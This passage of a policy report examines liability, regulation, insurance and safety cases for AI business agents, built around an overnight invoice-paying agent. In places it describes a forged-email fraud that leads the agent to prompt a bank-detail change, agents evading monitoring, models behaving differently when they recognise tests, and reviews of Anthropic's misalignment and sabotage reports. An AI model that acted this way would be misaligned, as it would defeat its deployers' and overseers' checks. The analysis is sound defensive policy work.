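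Some laws appear to avoid this problem by requiring an outcome. European data protection law makes the organisation that controls the processing responsible for meeting the law's principles and for showing that it has done so. The FCA's principles for financial firms work similarly. Reed and colleagues argue that regulators soften these duties in practice, since they tend to treat firms leniently if they followed official guidance. The effective standard is then "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but not absolute. If so, these laws differ less in practice from the test in the Air Canada case than they appear to.

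The developers of AI models are the most likely to escape liability. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps remain, especially for these developers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may begin to test those gaps.

### What the deployer can still control

The deployer chose to use the agent. Reed and colleagues argue that, in data protection, a decision to use an agent is a decision about how to process data, so a company can't separate the agent's acts from its own choice. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, notes in an issue brief that some agents pause for approval before each action and others run whole workflows unsupervised. It describes this as a design choice that the developer, the deployer or the end user may make.

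A deployer can also restrict the agent. Reed and colleagues conclude that a policy of reviewing the agent's decisions can't be enough, and that technical limits must stop the agent from going beyond what its deployer expects. The principle is sound, but the cases they cite support it only weakly. The ICO closed its investigation of Snap's chatbot in 2024 after the company improved its risk assessment, and the Hamburg regulator's case against the clothing company H&M was mainly about managers who had recorded details of their employees' private lives.

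The invoice agent shows how far this reply goes.

| Failure | Who could have foreseen it | What the manufacturer could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The agent believes a forged email and changes a supplier's bank details | Anyone familiar with invoice fraud | Let it pay only accounts already on file |
| A new model version mistakes credit notes for invoices | The developer, if it tested for this | Set a nightly cap at the bank, and try out each version first |
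| The agent and the accounting software read dates differently, so it pays bills twice | Perhaps nobody until they ran together | Block a second payment for the same invoice number |
| The agent tells one supplier what another charges | The manufacturer, which knows what is confidential | Keep other suppliers' prices out of its reach |

In the second and third cases, the manufacturer could limit the loss without understanding the fault. Knight Capital could have done the same with a working limit on its orders. This weakens the argument from knowledge and control, because a company can fairly be held responsible for the size of a loss even if it couldn't have predicted the cause. This point is weaker for an agent that needs confidential data to do its job, because a company can't cap the harm from a disclosure.

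A small company may also be unable to choose an agent's settings. If the developer fixes the agent's permissions and changes the model without notice, the company can only accept the agent or refuse it. Responsibility would be fairer if the law required developers to offer spending limits, reliable logs and warning of changes.

### Bringing the suppliers in

Reed and colleagues would keep the deployer as the main responsible party and extend some duties to its suppliers. Contracts are the simplest way to do this. The FCA already requires firms that outsource IT to make sure the provider discloses important developments, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the firm and its auditors access to data and premises. Cloud companies responded by offering special terms for financial customers. AI developers may resist similar terms, because they would be promising behaviour they can't predict.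 A single manufacturer would also have much less bargaining power than the banking industry.

Britain can regulate some suppliers directly. Under the critical third parties regime, the Treasury may designate a company if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system, or confidence in it. The company must then submit yearly self-assessments, test how it would cope with severe scenarios and take part in incident exercises. In July 2026 Reed and colleagues expected the government to designate major AI providers by the end of the year. The regime is meant to prevent system-wide disruption, so it would not address an agent that regularly overpays a few suppliers. Foreign governments may also object if Britain regulates their companies.

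Reed and colleagues suggest judging an agent's performance by asking whether it did at least as well as a human would in the same situation. This test resembles Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver, and expert witnesses could help a court apply it. Reed and colleagues add that companies already accept the risk that an employee will go rogue, but they also warn that agents built on similar models may all behave the same way. That weakens the comparison with an employee, because a faulty model could make the same mistake at a thousand companies overnight, whereas a rogue clerk harms one employer. A human standard may therefore be fair for a single decision but too low for the system as a whole.

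They would also replace much after-the-event review with oversight while the agent is running. The overseers, probably other AI systems, would have authority to suspend it. Microsoft funded the research, but it sells AI services, so the proposal to regulate suppliers more closely runs, if anything, against its interests.

### American checks on models

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. In October, the White House and leading AI companies released a separate voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono,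 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation of the most advanced systems.

Neither arrangement approves a business use. A government check would not establish that a model is fit to pay invoices, sort job applications or write advertisements, though the model could go on to do any of these. By contrast, the FDA authorised IDx-DR for one diagnosis in a defined group of patients. Model checks may still help a deployer indirectly if the government or the developer publishes the faults found.

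### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a human for certain agents. Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, recognise their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

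Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for the task. The deployer must also monitor the system, make sure any input data it controls are suitable, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it. Reed and colleagues regard most of these as duties of care, which a company can meet even if harm follows, but treat the duty to suspend as absolute.

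The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so it can be enough for someone to monitor the agent and be able to intervene. The Act is much harder to reconcile with a high-risk agent that works overnight while nobody is available to stop it. Oversight must suit the context, which leaves some room for argument, and no court has settled how much.

Most business agents, including the invoice agent, fall outside these duties because their uses aren't high-risk. The main list of high-risk uses includes recruiting and managing workers, deciding on people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, marking students' work and running critical infrastructure. If the manufacturer asked the same agent to rank job applicants, that use would be high-risk. The Act makes an exception for narrow procedural tasks, unless the system profiles people. A new instruction from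 an employee could therefore bring a general-purpose agent under the strictest part of the Act.

The oversight duties don't yet apply, even to high-risk uses, so there is no record of how well they work. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. A lighter duty does apply to the invoice agent. If a system deals directly with people, its developer must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. A supplier's employee who exchanges emails with the agent should therefore be told that it is AI.

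*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini and colleagues, 2026), the source of the term "runtime behavioural drift", concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. It also warns, as Reed and colleagues report, that training may reward an agent for evading its monitoring. Both problems make Article 14 harder to satisfy, because the overseer may be watching a system that no longer resembles the one the developer documented. A developer could limit the drift by fixing the model version and clearing the agent's memory between tasks, but this would make the agent somewhat less useful.

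Reed and colleagues object that a regulator can easily confirm that a company did its tests and kept its records, but this proves little about safety unless legislators chose the right tests and records. An overseer's name on a form is also easy to check but proves little by itself, and experiments on whether human reviewers catch errors give reason for caution about relying on them.

### Naming one person

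British financial regulation holds individual managers responsible as well as firms. Under the senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016, a person needs a regulator's approval before taking one of the most senior jobs. A written statement sets out what each manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but it must show that the manager failed to take steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken. Regulators therefore approve the person who answers for a bank's software, but generally leave approval of the software itself to the bank.

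A regulator has already used the regime against a manager whose firm relied on a supplier. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that another company in its group had built, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in April 2023. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed the outsourcing properly, and he had relied on the supplier's assurances about its readiness without enough scrutiny. He could have asked for better evidence without understanding every fault in the system. The chief executive who certifies a broker's trading controls is in a comparable position.

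The FCA's Mills Review recognises that agents will strain this arrangement, warning that responsible individuals may be unable to exercise "meaningful human control" (quoted by Reed and colleagues). It also argues that regulators and consumers need to know "what an agent did, on what authority, and with what result". That information would also help senior managers, who can't supervise an agent without it. The review recommends that the FCA develop its own AI-based supervision, partly to detect faults that spread through models shared by many firms. According to Reed and colleagues, it leaves future reform of liability law to settle whether autonomy could ever be a defence.

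The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raises a serious objection to naming one person as responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control over it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447. Accounts of both focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the design of the systems.

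A later case closely fits her description. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had been looking at a phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety practices, including its poor supervision of its drivers.

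SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) applies the idea to the common advice that every agent should have a named human owner. The owner may be an employee who approved a system they didn't design, can't fully inspect and have little power to stop. The article cites an interview study of 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management who had to explain and defend decisions that AI systems had made. The study is too small to show how common this is, but it does show how a company could assign responsibility to somebody without giving them any control.

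The senior managers regime guards fairly well against blaming someone powerless, because it applies to people with real power and holds them responsible only for what they could reasonably have done. But it covers only financial firms, so a manufacturer could easily name an accounts clerk with no control over the agent. An approval scheme would need to include a check that the named person can switch the agent off, read its logs, refuse a new version and spend money on fixing it. It should also keep the company liable, so that the company can't save money by letting the individual take the punishment.

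### Registering agents

A register would at least let a regulator see who is using which agent. In 2017 the European Parliament called for a register of advanced robots. The AI Act has a narrower version, an EU database in which developers must list most high-risk systems before selling them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes activity logs, real-time monitoring, and identifiers that would show other parties which agent they are dealing with. The ICO has asked about agent identifiers, which suggests it is interested in something similar.

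The strongest argument for a register is that it would help regulators recall a faulty model. If a developer discovered that its latest model pays duplicate invoices, a regulator could find every company that uses it and order them to stop. Without a register, the regulator would depend on the developer's customer list, which may name only the integrators. A register would also let an injured supplier look up the company behind an agent that had contacted the supplier in writing under an unfamiliar name.

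An agent is harder to register than a drone because one deployer can start hundreds of copies in a minute, and an agent may call on others that exist only for a single task. It makes more sense to register each use, such as "pays supplier invoices for this company", with the model version, the systems it can reach, its limits and a responsible person. That would still create many entries, which companies would have to update whenever something important changed. The burden of registering every minor office agent would outweigh the benefit, so a register limited to agents that can move large sums or alter important records seems more practical. Like China's digital ID cards for agents, an entry wouldn't show that the agent is safe.

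### Requiring insurance

Compulsory insurance makes sure somebody can pay. Britain already uses it for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates an injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer, so the victim doesn't have to work out which part of the software failed. This would be a considerable advantage with a rented agent, where the fault may lie with any of several companies.

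In 2020 the European Parliament recommended making operators of high-risk AI systems liable for up to €2 million for death or injury, and up to €1 million for property damage and some kinds of economic loss. It also recommended requiring them to carry insurance. The European Commission proposed a liability directive in 2022 without the insurance requirement, and withdrew it in 2025.

Insurers can also push companies to limit their agents by charging more for an agent with no spending cap or refusing to cover it. They need loss records to set those prices, but companies don't yet report agents' mistakes consistently. Some insurers have become more cautious. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company's general liability policy might therefore not cover its agent.

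Insurers also face the risk that a fault in a shared model will cause many claims at once. Suppose a thousand companies use the same invoice agent, each with a nightly cap of £100,000. Insurers could manage separate mistakes, because only a few companies would claim in any month. But if a faulty update made every agent spend up to its cap on the same night, the losses could reach £100 million. Insurers would have to limit how many users of one model they cover, or share the risk with reinsurers.

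Insurance also leaves some harms uncovered. Money can replace a mistaken payment but can't make a disclosed price list confidential again, and FCA rules bar firms from insuring against FCA fines. If cover is cheap, a company may prefer to pay for errors rather than prevent them. Insurance would therefore work best alongside hard limits on the agent, with the deployer paying the first part of every loss.

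## Whether a safety case can be made for a business software agent

An insurer that covers an invoice agent, or a regulator that approves one, has to judge how large the agent's losses could be without any record of past losses. Engineers have the same problem with a new reactor or aircraft. In many industries, they address it with a safety case, which is an argument from evidence that the system is safe enough.

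### How a safety case works

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the system and the conditions in which the case holds, including its assumptions. The objectives state how safe the system has to be, ideally as a number. The argument breaks the main claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, and the evidence supports each sub-claim. The case no longer holds if one of its assumptions fails. In their example for a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models), the developer allows for a year's worth of improvement from better tools and prompts, and must write a new case once the model has improved by more than that.

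The developer normally writes the safety case, an independent reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator then decides whether to go ahead. Much of the evidence could appear in an ordinary licence application, but a safety case also requires the developer to explain why that evidence is enough.

The nuclear industry was an early user of safety cases. Britain began to license nuclear sites after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, and operators came to justify the safety of each plant in writing. In other industries, safety rules mostly specified how companies should design their equipment. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because a company could follow every design rule without asking what might go wrong in its own plant. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain required a safety case for every offshore installation.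 The Ministry of Defence later extended the practice to military aircraft, including old aircraft already in service. Critics of safety cases still cite what happened to one of these aircraft.

Buhl and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers of frontier AI write safety cases too. A developer could argue that its model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the model wouldn't cause one even if it could. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried something similar. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* called this the first time a model developer had made "something like a safety case". *Frontier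 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran on the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

This work is about catastrophes, so a manufacturer couldn't use it to decide whether to trust an agent with its invoices. The manufacturer couldn't use the argument from inability either, because an agent that pays invoices has to be able to move money. It would have to rely mainly on safeguards.

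### A case for the invoice agent

Suppose the manufacturer pays about 200 invoices a night, averaging £2,000 each. It could begin by letting the agent pay only invoices of up to £10,000 from suppliers already on file, from one bank account, and only when the agent finds a matching purchase order and delivery record. Clerks would handle everything else. The agent would write to suppliers and colleagues only by choosing from a set of standard messages. It would run on one named version of the model and start each night with no memory of the night before.

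The main claim might be that, within this scope, the agent makes wrong payments no more often than the clerks did, and that losses in any one night cannot exceed £500,000. A wrong payment is one that goes to the wrong account, is for the wrong amount, repeats an earlier payment, or pays for goods that never arrived.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely gets an ordinary invoice wrong | Tests on several thousand old invoices, then a month in which it proposes payments while clerks still make them | Next year's invoices will resemble last year's |
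| It can pay only accounts on file | The bank refuses test payments to other accounts | The agent can't change the list or get somebody else to change it |
| A night's payments can't exceed £500,000 | The bank refuses a test payment that would breach the cap | The agent has no other way to spend money |
| Staff find wrong payments in time to recover most of the money | The manufacturer plants errors and records how long staff take to find them | Staff keep checking after months without a fault |
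| The agent in use is the one the manufacturer tested | The developer's version records, and a fixed set of test invoices that the agent repeats every night | The developer reports every change |

The tests give an upper limit on how often the agent should go wrong. If they miss a fault, the bank's controls limit how much money it can cost, and the morning check limits how long it lasts. The safety case doesn't cover the agent disclosing one supplier's prices to another, so the scope allows only standard messages. If the manufacturer wanted the agent to write its own emails, the case would need another claim and different evidence.

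An independent reviewer would probably learn most by attacking the assumptions. For example, a fraudster could get round the bank's list of accounts even though the agent can't edit it. Suppose one of the agent's standard messages asks a clerk to update a supplier's details. The fraudster emails the agent, posing as a supplier with a new bank account. The agent forwards the request, and the clerk, who has come to trust its messages, makes the change. The next night the agent pays the fraudster, and the bank allows the payment because the new account is on the list. The clerk could easily prevent this by phoning the supplier on the old number, but testing the list wouldn't reveal the problem, so the reviewer has to look for ways round it.

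The manufacturer couldn't write all of this alone, because only the developer knows how it tested the model and when it plans to change it. They could divide the work as railway signalling does. Under the European standard EN 50129, a supplier can write one safety case for a product, and a further case then covers each installation. The developer of an invoice agent could write a general case once, and each customer could add a few pages on its own limits, staff and suppliers. This would also reduce the work for reviewers. Buhl and colleagues list the capacity to review safety cases as an obstacle even for frontier AI, which only a handful of companies develop, and a thousand manufacturers would overwhelm any regulator that had to review each case from scratch.

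### Turning aircraft limits into software limits

Some of these safeguards resemble terms in Skydio's drone waiver, but they are weaker in software.

A business agent's equivalent of a geofence is a set of permissions and payment caps. A geofence works because a drone has only one position at a time, and that position largely determines whom it could hurt. An agent can do harm while acting within its permissions, for example by paying a genuine supplier twice. Its permissions can also combine. In the fraud above, permission to read email and message a clerk in effect allowed the agent to change a bank account. An agent with 10 permissions has 45 pairs of them, and one with 30 has 435, so a reviewer of a general-purpose agent soon has too many combinations to check. Payment caps are easier to evade, because a fraudster who learns of a £10,000 limit will send invoices for £9,900.

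For a business software agent, the equivalent of flight termination is the power to revoke its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into the bank and other systems. The bank or a separate program has to hold this power, because the agent's own software may be at fault. Revoking the keys stops new instructions but doesn't recall payments that the bank has already accepted. Some keys also keep working for a while after a company cancels the account behind them, and any other agent that the first one called on may have its own keys. Stopping the agent halfway through a task can also cause errors. If it has paid 90 suppliers but recorded only 60 of the payments, whoever takes over may pay the other 30 again. Because nobody is awake to revoke the keys, this has to happen automatically, for example when payments by midnight total twice the usual amount.

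Freezing the design of a software agent means fixing the model version. Model developers retire old versions, often within a year or two, so the manufacturer can't keep one indefinitely as it could an old machine. Even with a fixed version, the agent's behavior can change, because the accounting software changes, suppliers redesign their invoices, and a language model may treat the same invoice differently on two occasions. A test plan agreed in advance, like the FDA's change control plans for medical devices, would probably work better for the manufacturer than a freeze it can't maintain.

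The nearest equivalent to a parachute is a payment that the manufacturer can reverse. In Britain, a transfer by Faster Payments usually arrives within seconds, and the sender generally can't cancel it. Bacs, the older system, takes three working days and allows a short time to recall a payment. Requiring the agent to use Bacs would give the clerks a morning to check its work, at almost no cost. But unlike a parachute, which opens whatever caused the fall, a recall works only if somebody notices the mistake before the deadline. After that, the manufacturer can usually get the money back from a genuine supplier, but not from a fraudster. Britain's rules on reimbursing victims of payment fraud protect consumers and very small businesses, so a manufacturer of this size would have to bear the loss.

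### How many clean payments are enough

The manufacturer also needs to know how much testing would support the claim that the agent rarely makes mistakes. If the agent gets each payment wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* correct payments in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* correct payments with no errors, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. That value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

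Showing that fewer than one payment in 100,000 is bad therefore takes about 300,000 clean payments. At 200 a night, the manufacturer would need just over four years. Fifty manufacturers, each making 200 payments a night, could finish in a month. At a rate of one in 100,000, they would still make about 36 bad payments a year in total.

One bad payment during the test raises the number of payments needed to about 474,000, so the test is hard to pass even for a good agent. An agent with a true error rate of one in 200,000, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 payments without an error.

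Someone also has to establish that the payments were correct. Checking 300,000 payments at two minutes each would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of one auditor's time. Checking a random 3,000 would take 100 hours, but finding no errors would show only that the error rate was below one in 1,000. That could still mean ten incorrect payments a day across the fifty manufacturers.

Kalra and Paddock, of the American research institute RAND, made the same calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' actual death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion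 miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before the public used them. Waymo has since driven about 270 million miles, but it drove most of them after regulators let it carry the public.

Testing an agent that processes invoices is much cheaper than testing a self-driving car, since a developer could run the agent on a million old invoices without risking anybody's money. However, those invoices may not count as a million independent trials.

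#### When trials aren't independent

Suppose the 300,000 invoices come from 1,000 suppliers, with 300 from each. A supplier's invoices tend to look alike, so an agent that reads one correctly will probably read the others correctly too. In the extreme case, where it gets either all or none of a supplier's invoices right, the test contains only 1,000 separate trials and can show only that the rate is below one in 333. For less extreme cases, survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number in each group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With *m* at 300 and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the 300,000 invoices count as about 9,700 independent ones. That gives an upper bound of about one in 3,200, which is about thirty times weaker than if all the invoices were independent.

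Fraud is a harder problem because fraudsters choose which invoices to send. Tests on ordinary invoices estimate how often the agent goes wrong by chance. A fraudster looks for an unusual invoice that fools the agent and can then send copies to every company that uses it. An agent with no record of fraud may simply not have been attacked yet, and testing it on more ordinary invoices wouldn't show whether a fraudster could fool it. The manufacturer needs to have people try to fool the agent, and also needs limits on the agent that still hold after an attack succeeds.

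Each model update resets the count of payments to zero unless the developer can show that the new version behaves like the old one. If a new version arrives every three months, one manufacturer will make about 18,000 payments with each, which is enough to show, at best, a failure rate below one in 6,000.

Tests can also mislead if the model recognises them as tests and behaves differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its evidence and says such awareness may be more common than the company believes. A trial on live invoices, with clerks still making the payments, would be harder to recognise as a test than a trial on invented ones.

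Most manufacturers therefore could not prove a claim of one bad payment in 100,000. That may also be the wrong target. If an audit found that the clerks had got two payments in 1,000 wrong, the agent would need only 1,500 payments without an error, about eight nights' work, to show that it was no worse. That is achievable even after allowing for some correlation between invoices. Test results can therefore support the part of the safety case that covers ordinary mistakes, but for rare and expensive ones the manufacturer has to rely on the bank's controls and on getting the money back.

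### Certificates for an agent's autonomy

The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would cover only the agent's level of autonomy. A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a private company could issue them. The developer would present its evidence as an "autonomy case", which has the same parts as a safety case.

Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the role left to the user, from operator at level 1, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer at level 5. They suggest finding an agent's level by experiment. A tester runs the agent on a set of tasks without helping. If it reaches a chosen pass mark, it is at level 5. If not, the tester repeats the tasks while approving or rejecting its actions, as a level 4 user would, then adds advice, and keeps increasing the help until the agent passes. The amount of help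 it needed determines its level.

The certificate would cover the agent's model, tools, prompts and setting, so under a strict reading even rewording the prompts could make it lapse. A minor update might get a quicker review. The certificate would be stored in the agent's metadata, where other developers and their agents could read it before dealing with the agent.

A level 5 certificate would add almost nothing to the case for the overnight invoice agent, because level 5 is the top of the scale and so sets no upper limit. A level 4 certificate could be useful for an agent that is supposed to leave every invoice above £10,000 for a clerk. But the test uses a pass mark across many tasks, so an agent that skipped approval once in 500 invoices might still pass. If the bank refuses payments above £10,000, that is better evidence for the same claim.

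### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

Outside review of AI safety arguments has had its most thorough public test at Anthropic. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's 186-page report rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The commentary also notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse, which it had failed to notice earlier. A safety case that assumed those classifiers were working would have been wrong during that period.

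Anthropic's argument about misalignment rests on eight claims. One is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Four sub-claims support it, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the current models' training, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic says each one makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Whether they add up to "very unlikely" depends on whether they could all be misleading for the same reason. If each had a one in five chance of being misleading, and these chances were independent, the chance that all four were misleading would be one in 625. If a single flaw could undermine them all, it could be as high as one in five.

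Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

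A regulator that asked only whether the reviewers agreed with Anthropic would have missed most of this. Agreement based on a model's limited capabilities would also need renewing for each new model, because models improve. An invoice agent's safety case could last longer if it relied on the bank's spending cap, which a more capable model still couldn't exceed. It would still need new evidence on anything that depends on the model's conduct, including rates of misconduct measured in experiments.

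#### The terms of the review

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also been critical, finding that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion about those risks.

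For its next assessment, METR got much more access than it had in October, including extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers advance faster. Outsiders therefore still couldn't check much of METR's reasoning.

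*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR's published reviews criticise Anthropic plainly, which counts somewhat against the charge that it is too friendly. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a reviewer that depends on the company's permission can't insist on seeing a document. An approval scheme for invoice agents would need a regulator with the power to demand documents.

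Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too imprecise for anyone to verify. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the investigators. This concern applies less to invoices, because an auditor can usually establish whether a payment was right. A manufacturer could make its claims precise enough to be proven false. It could also publish its error counts without revealing much to competitors, although it might not want fraudsters to read about its controls.

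### When the case is only paperwork

The main objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. They can end up producing a long document that reassures people without leading to any changes in the system.

The standard example is the loss of an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, over Afghanistan in September 2006. Leaking fuel caught fire on an exposed hot pipe soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence team had already drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. BAE Systems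 had left about 40% of the hazards it identified "open" and about 30% "unclassified". *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a summary by the consultancy Risktec, reports that the safety case took four years to produce and quotes the review's verdict that it was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A manufacturer whose agent has run for six months without a complaint could easily make the same assumption, and so could its reviewer. Knight Capital's compliance staff did something similar when they listed the firm's existing controls without asking what would happen if its router malfunctioned.

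Readers of the inquiry disagree about how much to blame the method. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the inquiry found that relying on safety cases contributed heavily to the loss. But in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave wrote that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. That criticises how people did the work, but it only partly defends the method, because a method that fails whenever people are complacent will fail fairly often. Better evidence might settle the matter, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical research on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

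One reply is that the people writing the safety case could instead search for the rare conditions in which the agent fails. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes software that does this for autonomous systems. One language model writes a scenario, a second criticises it, and a simulator runs it. The software then either varies a scenario that caused trouble or tries something new. In the paper's simulations, it found more edge cases and hazards than the baseline methods. A developer could test an agent that handles invoices in the same way, trying combinations of, say, a credit note, a changed currency and a forwarded email until the agent makes a mistake. The language model writing the tests may miss the same problems as the one it is testing, so it would still be useful to have people try to make the agent fail.

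Haddon-Cave recommended making safety cases shorter and keeping the work in-house. He also suggested calling them "risk cases", a name that reminds the author to look for risks. In his speech to the *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference* in 2013, he recalled that the ministry had outsourced the Nimrod case and received a large amount of paperwork that missed obvious risks. A manufacturer that accepted a finished safety case from its agent's developer would be outsourcing the work in the same way. The developer can supply the general part, but the people who pay the invoices know which suppliers send unusual ones and which clerk would change a supplier's bank details because of an email.

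A regulator could also ask the manufacturer to state in advance what would prove the safety case wrong. For the invoice agent, this might be two duplicate payments in a month, or a planted error that staff took more than a day to find. If either happened, the manufacturer would have to switch the agent off until it had revised the case. An inspector could check compliance in an afternoon by comparing the payment records with the dates the agent was switched off, without having to judge the original argument.

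## Experiments on human supervision and agent behaviour

The manufacturer's safety case depends on the assumptions that staff will catch wrong payments and that the agent will rarely make them. Researchers have tested similar assumptions in other kinds of work. They found that people are unreliable at checking a machine's advice, and that AI models differ greatly in how they behave when nobody is checking.

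### How well people check automated decisions

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers can stop an AI system from discriminating. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with the help of an AI's recommendations. One version of the AI discriminated, and another was programmed to be fair. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased.

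The professionals did not reject the biased advice more often than the fair advice, so they were not screening out discrimination. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions, though not bias over nationality, so changing the software helped more than having a person review it. Bias may be unusually hard for a reviewer to see because it is a pattern across many applications rather than an obvious mistake in one.

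People can also pick up a bias from the software. In a University of Washington experiment, 528 participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and four of the five had equal credentials. Without AI advice, they picked white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it about 90% of the time. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, the researchers simulated the AI so they could control its bias.

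A wrong payment is like a misread X-ray in that an expert can usually establish the right answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy also fell among the most experienced, from 82% to 46%.

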